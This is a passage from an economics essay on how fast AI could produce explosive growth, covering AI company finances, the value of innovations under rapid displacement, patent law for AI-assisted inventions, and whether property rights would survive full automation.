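The economic feedback loop already operates inside AI companies. Anthropic's customers pay to use Claude, and the company spends the money on computing. More computing lets it serve more customers and train better models, which bring in more revenue. Kitson (2026) reports in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times as high as a year earlier and exceeded the $16.3 billion from the first half of the year.

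Anthropic's revenue alone didn't pay for this expansion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had an operating loss of $567 million. It spent about $1.03 for every dollar it earned, although part of that spending went into future models. Revenue growth slowed to about 47% over the quarter, from 144% in the previous quarter.

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns today. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Earning $895.4 billion would take about 13 years at the third quarter's pace, or less than two years if revenue kept growing 47% a quarter. The loop can therefore continue only if customers quickly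 find profitable uses for AI, and many of those customers are established firms that first have to reorganize.

One company's growth is also a poor guide to the economy's, because a company can grow by taking sales from competitors. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, or less than 0.1% of world output. If it grew twelvefold every year, it would roughly equal today's world output in three years, so that pace can't last.

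Unlike the representative firm in an economic model, an AI company can run out of money. If its revenue fell short of its commitments, it might have to cancel orders or sell itself to a competitor. Its chips would keep working for whoever bought them, so the economy would lose little existing capacity. But investors who had lost money would be slower to finance the next data centers, which would lengthen the interval between human-level AI and explosive growth even though AI had become no less capable.

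## Whether patents and property rights last, and what follows if they do not

Investors pay for research and data centers because they expect to own the results. Nearly all growth models assume they will, but a fast transition could weaken that ownership. A patent may lose its value within months if better ideas keep arriving. Ownership of machines depends on courts and police, which AI may change as much as it changes factories.

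### Why private research needs some monopoly

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) gave the standard account of why companies do research. Any number of people can use an idea at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. Romer's example is a disk drive that takes 10,000 hours of engineering to design. A firm can double its output of drives by adding a second factory and another 100 workers, without repeating the design work.

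This makes research hard to pay for in a perfectly competitive market. Competition pushes the price of a drive down to what it costs to make one more, so revenue covers the wages and the factory but leaves nothing for the design. A firm will invest in a design only if it can keep others from using it for a while and charge more than the cost of production. Patents, secrecy or encryption can make this possible.

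Earlier growth models avoided the problem. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, technology arrived from outside the economy and was free to everyone, and in Karl Shell's models of the 1960s, the government supplied it. Models that fix the share of output spent on research, such as Jones and Tonetti's, also leave out the profit motive. This omission matters little while the motive stays about as strong as it is now, but it means these models can't show what happens if faster progress makes each discovery less profitable.

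AI also extends the problem to skills. Romer contrasts a design with a person's ability to add, since training a second person costs as much as training the first. A trained AI model is more like the design, because it can be copied without repeating the training. If anyone could copy the best model, competition would push its price down to the cost of running it, and its developer couldn't recover the cost of training.

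### What an innovation is worth when rivals move faster

Suppose an innovation earns a profit of π a year until a rival's better product displaces it, which happens at a rate h. If investors discount future profit at a rate ρ (rho), the innovation is worth

π/(ρ + h)

With ρ at 5% and h at 10%, an innovation is worth 6.7 years of profit. If displacement becomes ten times faster, so that the average innovation leads for one year instead of ten, its value falls sevenfold, to 0.95 years of profit.

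A growing market makes up for some of the loss. If profit grows at a rate g for as long as the innovation leads, its value becomes

π/(ρ + h − g)

| Displacement (h) | Market growth (g) | Discount rate (ρ) | Value in years of initial profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 5% | 6.7 |
| 100% | 0% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 30% | 5% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 90% | 5% | 6.7 |
| 100% | 90% | 95% | 0.95 |

To make up the full loss, growth therefore has to rise by as many percentage points as displacement does. Explosive growth of 30% a year recovers very little of the loss. Full recovery takes continuously compounded growth of 90% a year, which doubles the market about every nine months.

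Even that assumes the discount rate stays at 5%. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay on who would own capital after full automation, Trammell and Patel say interest rates would probably be many times higher. Someone who can earn 95% a year by building machines won't accept 5% from a patent. In the last row, the discount rate rises as much as growth does, which cancels the benefit of the growing market.

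The formula leaves out the cost of making the discovery, which AI would reduce. If that cost falls tenfold while the discovery's value falls sevenfold, research becomes more profitable. If research stops being profitable, fewer rivals attempt it, which slows displacement. So faster displacement is more likely to limit private research than to end it.

Patent terms are badly matched to such an economy. A US patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, during which an economy growing 3% a year expands 1.8-fold. An economy that doubled every two years would expand a thousandfold over the same term, and one that doubled every year would expand a millionfold. To cover only a 1.8-fold expansion, a patent would have to last about 20 months in the first case and 10 months in the second. If the patent office took two years to examine an application, either patent would expire before the office granted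 it.

A patent's long term would often make little difference, because a patent stops rivals from copying a product but not from inventing a better one. At a displacement rate of 100%, fewer than one innovation in a hundred still leads its market after five years. The term would matter more if later products had to use the patented invention, because the owner could then charge for it, or refuse to license it, for most of the transition.

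### Fast displacement and cautious research

Rapid displacement may also change the kind of research firms choose. *Bridging Distant Ideas* models firms that innovate by combining existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields succeeds less often but brings a larger advance. In the model, AI helps with all combinations but helps most with distant ones. With the values in the main simulation, letting AI do 80% of research tasks makes success 1.9 times as frequent at a distance of one and 3.4 times as frequent at a distance of two.

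At first, that encourages bold research. But a bold discovery also creates more opportunities for other researchers, who then displace it sooner. As an invented example, suppose a bold discovery earns twice as much as a small one but loses its lead three times as fast. The table gives the value of each, measured in years of the small discovery's profit, at a 5% discount rate.

| Displacement of small and bold discoveries | Value of small discovery | Value of bold discovery |
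|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% a year | 17 | 25 |
| 50% and 150% a year | 1.8 | 1.3 |

When displacement is slow, the discount rate matters more than the threat from rivals, so the bold project is worth more, but when displacement is fast, the extra rivals reduce the project's value by more than the extra profit adds.

In the main simulation, firms aim for bolder discoveries until AI does about 80% of research tasks, and for smaller ones after that. Knowledge still grows faster, because discoveries come more often. In a variant where bold discoveries open up more opportunities and research is less crowded, firms switch to smaller discoveries when AI does about 25% of the tasks. Knowledge growth peaks at about 70%, and further automation slows it.

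These percentages depend on chosen parameters and are not estimates. The main version also assumes that AI never gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, which is odd for a period of rapid AI progress. The mechanism is more believable than the numbers, but it depends on bold discoveries creating more opportunities for rivals than small ones do. Without that difference, more automation would never make firms more cautious.

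*Bridging Distant Ideas* suggests that stronger and longer patent protection could encourage bolder research. In this model, that would work only if the protection held back better products as well as copies. This would reward the current leader by delaying the next advance, so it could easily slow growth overall.

### Patents on inventions made with AI

Patent law in the United States, the European Union and India requires a human inventor, according to *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, 2026). Stephen Thaler tested this rule by naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light, and various jurisdictions rejected his applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, a US appeals court confirmed that only a human can be an inventor, but it did not decide when people can patent what they invent with AI's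 help.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO)'s *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (November 2025) withdraws guidance from 2024 and treats AI as a tool. Whether or not the inventor used AI, the test is the same. A person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and complete idea of something that works. The office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so a company may well get its patent and face questions about who conceived the invention only in court.

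The guidance doesn't bind courts, which have yet to rule on its approach. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody, gives two examples of who may count as the inventor. A researcher who gives AI the genetic data of particular cancer patients and asks for genes that meet set conditions has a good claim. One who asks AI to find any possible treatment in all the cancer data would have to show creative selection or testing afterward. An earlier ruling suggests that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the entire patent.

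Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that investors should count doubt about inventorship as a separate risk when they value such inventions. A 30% chance that a court would cancel a patent would reduce its value from 6.7 years of profit to about 4.7, a much smaller loss than the one from tenfold faster displacement.

Human-level AI would make the problem far larger, because fully automated research would produce few valid patents under present law. If a company told its AI only to find a better battery, and the AI did the rest, no person would have conceived the invention. Legislatures could change the rule, and the patent profession has some sympathy for protecting such work. AIPPI's *USPTO issues new inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* restates the international association's view that AI's contribution alone shouldn't exclude an invention from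 protection.

Until the law changes, companies can rely on secrecy instead. It works well for a training method that never leaves a company's servers, so a software intelligence explosion depends less on patents than almost any other kind of progress does. Secrecy works badly for a drug or a machine that a competitor can buy and take apart, especially if the competitor has AI to analyze it.

Secrecy also makes it harder to raise money, because outsiders can't judge what they are buying. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They cite research that attributes much of the increase to the growing importance of technology and other assets that are hard to value from outside. Large investors, unlike small ones, can examine a private company's technology before they invest.

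### Property that depends on human enforcement

Critics of economic models of advanced AI have a deeper objection to treating property rights as fixed. Owning a company or a house usually means that an official record names the owner and the state will enforce that record. Enforcement requires officials who can detect violations and a government willing to act even against the powerful. Colonial and totalitarian regimes have shown how easily people lose their property when power changes hands. A government with AI officials and a robot army would depend on far fewer people than any government has before, so a model that keeps property rights fixed may leave out one of AI's main effects.

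In Trammell and Patel's essay, full automation gives nearly all income to the owners of capital. Without a steeply progressive global tax on capital, almost everything eventually belongs to the people who were richest at the transition and saved the most, or to their heirs. This outcome depends on governments continuing to honor today's property claims through an enormous change in who can do what. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi replied that such economic arguments often leave key assumptions unstated. A reader commenting on the essay predicts that AI systems will own most capital, because they will know better than people which new kinds to buy.

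Holding institutions fixed lets economists separate the effects of automation from those of political change, for which nobody has a tested model. Trammell and Patel, for example, present their work as an exploration of what follows if capital drives growth and AI eventually automates everything.

Trammell and Patel also consider whether democracy could survive. If democracy spread because industry gave workers economic power, as one theory holds, full automation would remove its foundation. They answer that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, for instance with engineered viruses, and that this ability may stay widely shared. The same commenter objects, more convincingly, that such weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a state would treat a population able to use them as a danger to reduce.

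Competition between countries is a stronger reason to expect governments to respect property. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who responds to a tax increase in one by putting all new investment in the other. They calculate that the second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at an interest rate of 5%, and in less than a year at 100%. Seizing machines would deter investors even more than a tax would, so a government that did it could fall behind very quickly. But this restraint weakens once a country is so far ahead that it no longer needs outside investors.

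The critique also matters more for who becomes rich than for how fast output grows. Growth requires someone to keep building machines, but the state could do that, so growth could continue without private ownership of them. Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital while AI entrepreneurs compete and try out new products.

### Concentrated power

Governments could also protect property selectively. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho examines an extreme case as a warning, not a forecast. In his scenario, competition with China and the need for growth lead the US government to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules on land use, energy, data protection and intellectual property. The government then finances these companies, limits competition among them and takes charge of their security. The companies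 use their advantages to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics.

Most of these steps would speed up capability takeoff. Exemptions would let companies build data centers sooner and train on more data, though the owners of that data would lose out. Carvalho also notes that competition reduces profits and therefore the incentive to invest, which gives a government that wants fast progress a reason to favor particular companies. As in Romer's model, monopoly profits would encourage investment, but here the state would grant the monopoly directly, on a national scale.

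The later stages of the scenario are much worse. Once the elite no longer needs workers or soldiers, it has little reason to support public education or a basic income. Carvalho warns that there may be no growth takeoff and that output could even shrink. The models described earlier imply the opposite, since replacing workers raises output as long as the owners keep investing. Carvalho could be right about output only if the owners stopped investing or political conflict destroyed more than they built.

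The scenario also depends on AI staying expensive and hard to copy. Carvalho acknowledges that cheap, openly available models would shrink the leading companies' market power. He came to see this as more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

### Longer or shorter

Weak property rights over machines would probably lengthen the time between human-level AI and explosive growth. The cheap machine workers described earlier, which yield twice their cost each year, produce 40% growth at a saving rate of 25%. If fear of seizure cuts the saving rate below 20%, growth falls below 30%.

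Insecure property would delay slow projects most. Those machine workers earn back their price in six months, so a 10% yearly risk of seizure would hardly deter a buyer. At the same risk, a nuclear plant that takes ten years to build would have a 65% chance of being seized before it produced any power. Energy takes longer to expand than most other industries even when property is secure, so insecure property would further delay one of the slowest parts of the transition.

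A government could instead shorten the interval by directing investment. If it imposed a saving rate of 50%, the same machine workers would give 90% growth, before accounting for construction delays. Governments can also pay for research whose results are free to everyone, as in Shell's models. The United States has already taken a step toward directing research. Carlton Fields' *USPTO AI inventorship guidance charts new path forward for AI-assisted inventions* mentions a presidential order for the "Genesis Mission," a national effort to speed up discovery with AI. But officials might choose the wrong projects, and when growth could be 90%, misdirecting investment for a year is very expensive.

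Weak patents help existing technology spread but discourage the search for new technology. Suppose a patent holder charges twice what a machine worker costs to make. Buyers who save 25% of output then get half as many machines, and growth is 15% instead of 40% unless the patent holder reinvests the extra profit. Free copying would immediately remove the markup, along with the reward for designing the next machine.

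The net effect depends on how much machine workers cost when human-level AI arrives. If they are already cheap enough for 30% growth, the economy mainly needs more of them, and free copying shortens the interval before explosive growth. If they still cost as much as the people they replace, their price must first fall about elevenfold, and someone has to pay for the research that lowers it.
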